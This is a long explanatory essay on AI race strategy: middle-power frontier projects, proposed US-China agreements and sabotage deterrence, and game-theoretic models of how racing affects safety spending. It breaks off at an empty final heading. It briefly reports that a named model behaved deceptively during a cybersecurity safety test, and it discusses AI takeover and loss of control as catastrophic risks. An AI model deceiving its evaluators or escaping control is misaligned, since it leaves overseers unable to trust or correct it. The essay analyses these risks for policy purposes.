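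Using an open-weight model is far cheaper than building one, and nobody can switch it off once a country has downloaded it. Brookings concedes that near-frontier Chinese models weaken the commercial case for training another general model. Abecassis and colleagues reply that licences may forbid military use and that security agencies may stop developers from releasing future models. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests that "good enough" AI could meet many countries' needs, but that they may still want frontier models for a few demanding uses. One such use is cyber defence, where an attacker may have a better model than the defender.

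Relying on Chinese models could also replace one dependence with another. Wang's *In the age of AI sovereignty anxiety* reports that a Chinese academic has urged Beijing to make its technology indispensable to middle powers while Donald Trump is president. If China stopped releasing models, countries could keep using the copies they already had, but those would fall further behind every month.

Other countries could coordinate and specialise instead of each building everything at home, as García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) propose in *Programmable Sovereignty*. Safety testing is a good candidate because it takes skilled people and relatively few chips. Britain's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 behaved deceptively during a cybersecurity test, although Britain had no part in building the model. But testers need access, which a developer or its government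 can refuse. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey add that many of the decisions that make a model safe come during training, when outside testers have no say.

Chatham House, a British think tank, lists four strategies for middle powers (specialise, align with a superpower, share resources or hedge) and finds that none guarantees full sovereignty. Countries can combine these strategies. A country that tests American models, keeps a Chinese one in reserve and shares a data centre with its neighbours would be fairly hard to coerce, at a small fraction of Leicht's price.

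### Another racer or a cautious voice?

A middle-power frontier project might make AI development more dangerous. It would add another developer with a reason to skip safety tests to catch up, and another target for spies. Governments that had spent hundreds of billions would want results before the next election. The number of competitors also affects the level of danger in formal models of AI races.

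Leicht's version would be especially likely to race. Leicht argues that a project a few months behind the frontier is not worth having, because in a crisis the United States would keep the best models to itself. If that is right, the project could hardly accept a three-month delay for safety. Abecassis and colleagues also write that time to act is running out, and they offer members stronger military capabilities, whereas Bengio's own 2023 plan forbade its laboratories to seek military dominance.

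A project owned by several democracies could be a voice for caution, because it would not have to please shareholders or win customers every quarter and could spend longer on making models trustworthy. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that members would gain influence over what training rewards and how fast development goes, influence they do not get by renting an American model. One hope in the Oxford blueprint is a "race-to-the-top", in which other developers adopt better practices to compete for the same researchers. Members would also have more weight in negotiations over international limits.

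Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey admit that a partnership would not favour safety by default. Anthropic is an awkward precedent, since it calls for limits on AI development while its own models advance the frontier. To matter in negotiations, the project would also have to be close enough to the leaders to make them hurry. If it were two years behind, it would put little pressure on them, but they could ignore its views on safety.

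Much would therefore depend on what members agreed before they caught up, such as which tests a model must pass and who could stop a training run. The blueprint makes responsible development a goal but sets no such conditions, and a government would find them harder to accept once it had a frontier model at stake. The Brookings plan mostly avoids the problem, because a coalition that adapts existing models for hospitals and power grids gives OpenAI or DeepSeek little reason to speed up.

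## The case for an agreement that includes China

Supporters of an agreement with China think neither a single country nor a group of allies should race to build superintelligence, because it would hardly matter who built it if nobody could control it. They would rather the United States and China restrain each other. Some want a treaty that forbids superintelligence until someone can show how to build it safely, while others would keep developing AI slowly under joint rules.

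### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions that the case for racing needs: that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They then ask what would happen to a country that raced, without taking a position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence.

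If an American AI project were about to make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would have reason to strike the data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. The United States could hardly hide a project that needed so much power and so many chips. Security strong enough to stop Chinese spies from stealing the research might lead China to turn to force, but if the spies succeed, China keeps up and the United States gains little by racing.

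A country that built an AI system able to defeat any army might lose control of it, and such a system would threaten its owner as much as anyone else. Katzke and Futerman also think a decisive advantage would probably require a very fast jump in ability, because rivals would notice a slow one and either match it or interfere. A fast jump would leave little time to work out how to control the system.

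Even if the system stayed under control, only a few people would control it. The company, project leader or security officials in charge would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup much easier. They would also have built the system quickly and secretly, with no public say in how it worked.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma: each most wants both to hold back, but will race if it expects the other to race. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

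### Does the conclusion follow?

The argument works well against people who share Aschenbrenner's view that a short lead could disarm a nuclear power. If they consider a Chinese victory an emergency, they cannot dismiss the possibility that China would attack to prevent an American one. The argument is weak against people who mainly want American companies to win customers. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and say that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

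But much of the conclusion depends on the assumed payoffs, which are 2 for winning alone and 10 for mutual restraint. Someone who thinks an American victory would be better than a long stand-off with China would reverse that order, and so would want to race even if China held back. The three dangers are good reasons to put a low value on winning, but nobody knows how low that value should be.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational government does race. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider a Chinese success as bad as losing control, racing is safer. The example leaves out war. If racing also brought a 15% chance of an equally disastrous war, its total risk would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5%, which is higher than the 20% risk of holding back.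 An agreement would help by reducing that 20%.

A race might not lead to war. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over activity that seems harmless. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a strike might not destroy the programme. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become more likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

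Katzke and Futerman reply that if China does not take superintelligence seriously, the United States has no reason to race. But Aschenbrenner expects China to take it seriously later, so an American government might still want to finish first. The weakness of that plan is that a huge American programme would probably prompt China to take superintelligence seriously.

Winning the AI race could concentrate power dangerously, whether the winner is the United States or China. This danger undermines the claim that an American victory would protect democracy, but it supports American restraint only if China is restrained too.

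### Is racing in anyone's interest?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a similar case from national self-interest. They begin with the payoffs that they think supporters of racing have in mind, and revise them three times:

| Outcome for one country | Racers' view | After adding the dangers of a race | After doubting a decisive advantage | After adding the gains from cooperation |
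|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It alone holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Those who favor racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. In the last column, racing is better only if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers is meaningful. The first revision makes a race hurt both sides more, but that leaves the order the same, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The argument therefore depends on the other two revisions. It would be stronger if the first revision had also lowered the payoff for racing alone, since a country without competitors can lose control of its AI too.

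They list five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm: an AI takeover, deliberate misuse, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Technical work on making AI follow its designers' intentions directly addresses only the first. Addressing the others also requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build however capable the AI is.

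Racing would also make technical safety work less useful. Much of this work consists of testing models for dangerous abilities, and a test is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when a model fails it. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to use each generation of models for safety research before a more dangerous one replaces it.

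They place a lower value on winning because a small lead may not be decisive. A country might need to be many generations ahead, and a rival could prevent that by stealing the leader's model. This is plausible, but it weakens their warning that China might start a preventive war, because China has less reason to start one if AI gives nobody a decisive advantage.

They do not say whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because they see no sign that China is racing now. They also fear that if the United States races, it could prompt China to do the same.

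Both philosophers wrote the October 2026 paper on the "triple risk" of a race with Matthew Rendall, so the two papers are not independent support for the same view. The later paper argues that a country that races could be overtaken, end up in a war, or lose control of its AI. The risk of being overtaken is the weakest of these objections, because a country can also fall behind by not racing. It counts against racing only if an American effort makes China try harder.

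Rendall and colleagues describe ways an AI race could lead to war besides a deliberate strike on data centres. Faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might let AI decide when to launch. A race would also raise tensions over Taiwan and its chip factories. They also discuss the risk of losing control of AI, citing the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which 40% saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. The least careful of several competitors could decide the outcome for everyone.

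### What the two countries could agree on

The most restrictive proposal is to limit frontier training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they admit that better AI methods could make it less effective and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

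Another idea is to give one international project a monopoly on the most advanced research. Rendall and colleagues trace this idea to the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans of 1946, which would have placed atomic energy under international control but never took effect. MacAskill's proposed AGI project could become close to such a project if China joined, but the founding members he proposes are all American allies.

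Sharing safety research would require much less of either side. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods that prevent it. Rendall and colleagues think such research could succeed even if everything else failed. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that stop people from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. AI is a harder case than nuclear weapons because a method that makes a model obey its owner also makes it a more reliable weapon.

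MacAskill has a plan for governments that cannot agree on much in advance. In *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (Forethought, January 2026), he suggests that the United States commit now to pausing frontier development for one month when AI begins to dramatically speed up its own progress. A panel of experts would decide when that point had come. Countries that also paused, and let others verify it, could send delegates to a convention to draft treaties on AI, new weapons, resources in space and other urgent problems.

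By waiting, leaders would see the danger more clearly and could use better AI to help them negotiate. The United States could also pause for a month without losing its lead, provided the lead was longer than that. But a month may be too late if AI improves within weeks. MacAskill also expects the United States would probably still make the final decisions, so China might see little point in attending.

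### Plan A

The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release in July. The group, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had published a widely read forecast of an AI disaster the year before. *AI 2040* instead recommends a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

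The plan restricts AI development without halting technology in general. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, and in the scenario the world economy grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the deal pauses improvements in AI software from about 2030 but lets the supply of chips keep growing. Companies may still study new algorithms, but they must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. More chips would let developers run large models whose reasoning people can read, which is probably safer than making small models smarter in ways nobody can follow.

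The AI Futures Project describes an arrangement it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". To discourage cheating, the United States and China would each put their data centres where the other could destroy them. Almost all the American ones would go to Mongolia and the Chinese ones to Canada. Each side's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep working.

Forethought is sympathetic to the plan but thinks a failed agreement could be far more dangerous than none. Total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 25 times faster (5²), and a process that would have taken a year would take two weeks. If it broke down in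 2040, the explosion would be 625 times faster (5⁴), and the same process would take about 14 hours.

The other side might not notice the cheating in time, or might notice and do nothing. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and join the race. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation if it strikes first. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage the victim from punishing the cheat. The victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the cheat from rebuilding, and by then these would be most of the physical economy.

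Forethought's alternative is to stop adding chips and improve software slowly. A country that cheated would then have less computing power to exploit. Governments could also build more chips later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. The drawbacks are that software leaks more easily to secret projects and that the resulting AI may be harder to understand.

### Would either side sign, and would it keep its word?

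The other camps object that a rival could cheat, and that a small secret programme might be enough to win. Katzke and Futerman answer that checks need not be perfect, because both sides lose so much in a race that neither has much reason to start one. This answer works for an agreement under which cheating brings a modest gain, but less well for Plan A, where the growing stock of chips makes cheating more tempting every year.

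The terms are also a problem. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would attract China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. If the deal instead protected a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment. By Forethought's figures, the deal would shrink the American lead in compute from ten to one (80% of the world's total against China's 8%) to less than two to one by 2040 (35% against 20%). If the agreement then collapsed without the promised destruction, China would be much better placed to win than it is today.

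Supporters of a race or a coalition also warn that democracies will give China the lead if they restrain themselves and China does not. This is consistent with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's analysis, which gives holding back alone the lowest score in all four tables. The warning is a good objection to a one-sided pause of any length, but it applies to a treaty that binds both countries only if one of them can break it unnoticed. Whether inspectors could prevent that is partly a technical question.

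### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Some people think threats could hold back a race without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one country made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin covertly, go on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Every country would expect this response, so none would make such a bid.

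*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, explains the argument that great powers would use force to stop a rival from being the only one with superintelligence, because they would fear for their survival. Katzke and Futerman start from the same fear. They see a preventive attack as one of the main dangers of a race, while Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of such an attack to keep the peace.

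Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that such threats might buy time, but doubt that they would work for long. Sabotage can stop a giant data centre, but it does little to stop the spread of better algorithms and chips, which may eventually make giant data centres unnecessary. Developers will also improve their defences. If cyberattacks stopped working, a country could carry out its threat only with missiles, and it might target the wrong building.

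The threats also work only if everyone knows where the limit is. A rival may not be able to tell an ordinary new model from a bid for dominance. Leaders who did not believe in superintelligence might cross the limit without realising that anyone cared. Rivals that expected to fight over AI would have reason to build systems that seek power and treat other countries as enemies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether deterrence or an open race is more likely to cause a nuclear war. They prefer cooperation because it need not involve military threats.

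### Why keep export controls?

Someone who wants an agreement with China has several reasons to support export controls, even though such controls seem to be part of racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing partly as an effort to slow down competitors, but a country can deny its rival chips without speeding up its own AI.

Export controls make access to chips something to offer China in an agreement. If China can already buy all the chips it wants, it gains less by accepting inspections. Belfield's plan offers chips as a reward for good regulation. The same controls could be used to punish cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point for enforcement, and cutting off chips would be much less dangerous than bombing a data centre.

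Controls also affect what happens if an agreement fails. In Plan A, each country keeps a reserve of computing power that the other cannot destroy, in proportion to its share before the deal. If both sides carried out the promised destruction, the United States would again have ten times as much computing power as China. Every chip sold to China before the negotiations would reduce that advantage and weaken America's protection against a broken promise.

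This leverage is useful only if Washington is willing to give some of it up. If Beijing believes the controls will stay whatever it signs, it has no reason to make concessions to have them lifted. The United States can also waste its leverage by selling chips too early. Under its H200 policy, for example, the Trump administration asked for a share of the revenue but no limits on Chinese AI development.

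## What racing does to spending on safety

People who oppose a race to AGI usually say that it makes developers careless. Researchers have modeled this mathematically since at least 2013. In most of their models, each competitor chooses its safety effort (the time, money and compute it spends on making AI safe instead of more capable), and more safety effort lowers its chance of coming first. The models show what has to be true for a race to reduce safety, and sometimes that a policy that sounds cautious would make things worse, but they can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

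### Why a narrow lead is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that many later ones start from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

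Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards that other team. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without losing:

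1. If the leader wins with safety level *s*, the follower gets (1 − *e*) × *s*.
2. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, and would then get about *s* − Δ.
3. The follower therefore stays behind as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, or 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

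With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. The follower could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, but it already gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by losing, so it has no reason to try. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.4, which is better than the 0.28 it would get by losing. The follower never overtakes the leader in this model, but the threat that it might makes the leader take risks it would rather avoid.

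In this example, either widening the lead or reducing the enmity can halve the chance of disaster. Widening the lead from 0.3 to 0.45 gives 0.45/0.6, or 0.75. Cutting the enmity from 0.6 to 0.4 gives 0.3/0.4, which is also 0.75. Supporters of a national race tend to want a wider lead, while supporters of an agreement tend to want less enmity.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when there are more teams, and when teams know less about one another. The table shows the results of their formulas for an enmity of 0.6 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

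| Chance of disaster | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | 17% | 44% | 67% |
| Each team knows only its own | 58% | 66% | 75% |
| Everyone knows every team's | 48% | 59% | 72% |

More teams mean more danger in every row, with one exception. A team that has no idea where it stands will win half the time against one equal rival, so by cutting safety it risks spoiling a prize it had a good chance of winning anyway. Against four equal rivals it would win only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by gambling. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Extra teams then reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

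In this model, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', which surprised the people who built it. Once teams know their own capabilities, learning their rivals' too can lower or raise the risk. It lowers the risk slightly in the table, but if the enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2, it raises the risk for two teams from 33% to 42%.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. They add a number, *m*, for how decisive the race is. The competitor with the higher score wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × gap)), where the gap is the difference in scores. With a gap of 0.1, the stronger competitor wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 10, and 99% if *m* is 50. Races are usually more dangerous when *m* is high,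 because a small cut in safety then greatly increases the chance of winning.

Rivals who can see each other's capabilities may relax if they find they are far apart, or cut corners on safety if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the relaxing effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive. In their simulations with an enmity of 0.9, openness stops being safer when *m*, the measure of decisiveness, reaches about 6. At that level, a capability gap of 0.1 gives the stronger side a 65% chance of winning.

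They illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles without showing that it had them. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, however, was a public demonstration, and it started a space race because it showed that the two countries were close. Inspections under an AI agreement could therefore calm a country that overestimates its rival. But they could alarm two countries that turn out to be level shortly before AGI, unless the agreement also limits what they do next.

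### Two countries that would both prefer caution

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, give each of two countries only two choices: to develop AGI carefully or to race. Their model has four quantities:

- *A* is what a country gets if it reaches AGI first.
- *B* is what it gets if it comes second.
- *c* is the cost to each country of the extra danger if either of them races.
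- *x* is the chance that a careful country still comes first when the other one races. It is less than 0.5.

The first-mover advantage, *A* − *B*, is the extra benefit a country expects from reaching AGI first rather than second. When both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. A country that races alone raises its chance to 1 − *x*, an increase of 0.5 − *x*. It therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*.

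Let *A* be 100, *B* 40, *x* 0.3 and *c* 5. Racing alone gains 0.2 × (100 − 40) = 12, which is more than *c*, so a country should race even if it is sure its rival will be careful. Suppose a promise of benefit sharing raises *B* to 80. Racing alone then gains 0.2 × (100 − 80) = 4, which is less than *c*, so a country that is sure its rival will be careful should be careful too.

| What the two countries do | One country's payoff if *B* = 40 | Its payoff if *B* = 80 |
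|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 70 | 90 |
| It races and its rival is careful | 77 | 89 |
| Both race | 65 | 85 |
| It is careful and its rival races | 53 | 81 |

The middle column is a prisoner's dilemma: each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 65, when they would have got 70 if both had been careful. In the last column, if both countries are careful, neither has a reason to start racing, because its payoff would fall from 90 to 89.

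But a country that expects its rival to race should still race, because racing gives it 85 and being careful gives it 81. Both countries lose 5 from the danger as soon as one of them races, so a careful country with a racing rival takes that loss and also lowers its own chance of being first. With these numbers, a country should be careful only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will be (the gain from racing, 4, divided by the loss from danger, 5). With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a confidence of only one in nine was enough, mainly because they assumed that winning alone is worth very little. Generous benefit sharing lowers the threshold here too. If *B* were 95, it would be 20%.

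### Catching a cheat in time

Countries can change course, so Abraham and colleagues also let them choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each can then promise to be careful until the other races, and to race in every round after that. With the first set of numbers, where a single choice led to a race, and ignoring any profits before AGI, a country that keeps its promise expects 70. If it cheats, it expects 77 if AGI arrives in that round, and 65 otherwise, because its rival will start racing too. Cheating is the better choice only if the chance of AGI arriving in that round is more than 5/12 (about 42%).

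The threat of a future race can therefore keep two countries careful even when they would otherwise face a prisoner's dilemma. A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice cheating and react. If that takes a month, AGI is unlikely to arrive first, but if it takes three years, the threat may not deter cheating. Caution is also easier to sustain if two careful countries earn more from their AI before AGI than two racing ones, and harder if a country that cheats makes quick profits.

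Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result in a model where two companies can change speed at any moment. They think it might also apply to the United States and China. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed, *g*, which is a fraction of the fastest possible speed of AI development. If the best AI gets ahead of safety, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Let *u* be how quickly a company's profit grows with its own progress, and *v* how quickly it shrinks with its rival's. There are two important levels of risk:

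- Below (1 − *g*)(*u* − *v*), the companies cannot sustain a safe pace, and racing is stable.
- Between that level and (1 − *g*)*u*, racing and a safe pace are both stable, so expectations decide.
- Above (1 − *g*)*u*, a safe pace is stable and an unconditional race is not.

If *u* is 2, *v* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the two levels are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up so that *g* is 0.75, they fall to 0.25 and 0.5. A constant risk of 0.6 could have led to a race before, but now favours restraint. So besides making AI safer, better safety research makes it easier for rivals to slow down. A leader may still refuse to wait if AI is already so far ahead of safety that catching up would take too long.

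Fudenberg and Koh then assume that companies can hide new models for a while before releasing them. In the middle range of risk, companies can sustain a safe pace only if this delay is short, because a long delay lets a company that cheats build a bigger lead before anyone responds.

### When dearer chips make AI safer

Export controls make computing power scarcer and more expensive for whoever faces them. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what the price of compute does to safety when developers buy compute and divide it between making AI safe and making it perform well. Three numbers decide the answer:

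- α is how strongly safety responds to compute spent on safety.
- β is how strongly performance responds to compute spent on performance.
- θ is how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves.

If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by *k*, the odds that its system is safe are multiplied by *k* to the power α − θβ. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, the odds of safety are 4 to 1 (a probability of 80%), and cheaper chips let the developer double both kinds of spending. If θ is 0.5, the probability rises to about 83%. If θ is 1.5, it falls to about 77%, because the new abilities create danger faster than the extra safety work removes it.

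For identical competitors, more expensive compute therefore makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β. In that case, they may well buy less of everything, including safety, and still be safer, because a weaker system needs less work to make it safe. If θ is low, expensive chips mainly deprive safety researchers of compute. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI, so it is hard to know which case applies.

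A government could also subsidise chips for only one developer. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wishes, because the favoured developer no longer has serious competition and can be careful. (This assumes that AGI is worth the same whenever it arrives, so developers have no reason to hurry except competition.) A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely.

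Favouring the more careful competitor may even backfire. Suppose one developer thinks a disaster would be twice as bad as its rival does, and it gets half-price chips. The less careful rival then falls behind and cuts safety to keep up, and the careful developer may be unable to offset the added danger. If the less careful developer gets the cheap chips instead, it is under less pressure and spends more on safety, while the careful one still cuts little. Subsidising the less careful developer is better for safety under many of the parameter values that Jensen and colleagues tried, especially when both developers can cause a disaster and θ is low.

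The answer changes if "careful" means knowing that safety is hard, while the other developer believes it is trivially easy. In that case, if only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to help the careful developer. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of values, but they have not proved that the patterns always hold.

### What this means for export controls

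In Armstrong and colleagues' model, controls on China make an American leader safer if they widen its lead, but they may also increase enmity between the two countries. If the lead grows from 0.3 to 0.45 while enmity grows from 0.6 to 0.9, the leader's safety level stays at 0.5, because 0.3/0.6 and 0.45/0.9 are equal.

The RAND model is harder to apply because it treats the two countries as equals. Controls could still reduce the temptation to race by making a race less likely to succeed. If *x* rose from 0.3 to 0.42 for a country without enough chips, that country would gain 0.08 × 60 = 4.8 by racing alone, just under the cost of 5. The other country's temptation might not change.

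The models differ most over what a country does when it falls behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a follower that is far enough behind gives up, so it never builds an AI that could hurt anyone. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the follower cuts safety to stay in the race. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, but a capable and very hostile one may behave differently. Controls would be most dangerous if they hurt China enough to anger it but not enough to take it out of the race.

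*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar danger, using a model in which each country can pause or race and racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. When one country is well ahead, the leader may fear a catastrophe enough to pause, while the laggard races because it sees its only chance to overtake. The paper calls this outcome "Subversion". When the countries are level and neither fears a catastrophe enough to pause, both race.

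*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little experimental evidence about laggards. People played a simplified race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development in each round, and those who fell behind turned to unsafe development. Players were also much more likely to choose it if their opponent had done so in the previous round, whereas a higher risk to themselves had a smaller and statistically uncertain effect. This is some reason to doubt that a country will calmly give up once it is losing, although governments may behave differently from players in a laboratory game.

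### What this means for a coalition

A coalition that merges its members' projects reduces the number of teams. In the last row of the table above, going from five teams to two would cut the chance of disaster from 72% to 48%. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reach a similar result for companies in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). When an industry splits a fixed pool of resources among more firms, more of it goes to speed and less to safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on the number of firms.

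By the same logic, a separate frontier project run by middle powers would increase the risk. Adding a third team raises it from 48% to 59% in that row. But the calculation assumes that all the teams are equally hostile to one another, and a middle power such as Canada is much less hostile to the United States than China is.

A looser coalition could leave its companies separate and bind them to common rules. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much that could achieve for three companies moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the transition takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule on how much compute goes to research, the transition takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%.

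The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. They are illustrations, not forecasts, so the comparison between policies is more useful. Each company gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger it creates, and it also hopes to win the prize before its rivals. If one company slows down alone, its rivals only partly follow, so the industry gets much less than the full benefit of slowing down. A coalition faces the same problem if Chinese developers are close behind and its rules do not bind them.

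Emery-Xu and colleagues add a reason to expect democracies to race more safely against one another than against an autocracy. They assume democracies care more about avoiding disasters than autocracies do. Under that assumption, a democracy racing an autocracy chooses less safety because it has to respond to a less careful rival. A coalition of democracies can remove the pressure its members put on one another, but not the pressure from a rival outside it.

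### What this means for benefit sharing

Benefit sharing helps in nearly all of these models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets 1 − *e* when another team wins safely, where *e* is enmity, so sharing benefits has the same effect as lowering enmity. For example, raising the loser's payoff from 0.4 to 0.6 is the same as cutting enmity from 0.6 to 0.4.

In the RAND example, *B* had to rise by 40, from 40 to 80, if *A* stayed at 100. If the winner pays for the benefits, a transfer of 20 is enough, because it lowers *A* to 80 and raises *B* to 60. The gap between *A* and *B* is 20 in both cases.

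*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how sharing can stop companies from deploying AGI too early. The formulas also appear in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026). Let *V* be the value of AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, *D* the damage each competitor suffers in a disaster, π the chance that the AGI is safe, and *S* the share of the value that goes to the loser. There are two thresholds:

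- Deploying first is better than coming second once *V* exceeds *I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*)π).
- Deploying first is worth doing at all only once *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) ÷ ((1 − *S*)π).

Suppose *I* is 10, *D* is 100, π is 0.8 and the loser gets nothing. The thresholds are then 12.5 and 37.5. If AGI is worth 20, deploying it first has an expected value of −14, compared with −20 for coming second. Each competitor therefore races to deploy AGI even though it expects a loss, which is why the 2025 paper calls the range between the thresholds the "suicide region". If the loser gets 40% of the value, both thresholds are 62.5 and the region disappears.

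A promise to share the benefits can prevent a race only if countries trust the winner to keep it. If a country thinks there is only an even chance that the winner will keep a promise to raise *B* from 40 to 80, it should treat *B* as 60. It then gains 0.2 × 40 = 8 by racing alone, and both countries race again. The effect also depends on what the winner shares. Medicines or access to a finished model raise *B*, but if a country gets chips it can use for its own frontier research, Jensen and colleagues' results apply, and cheaper compute may make the race less safe.

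*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader shares other technology while the race is still on, and the laggard agrees to stay out of the dangerous field. The pact can enforce itself because each side would lose something by breaking it. But when the rewards of leading are high, it works only if the gap between the two sides is moderate. A laggard that has almost caught up would be giving up too good a chance of winning.

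### Which assumptions carry the result

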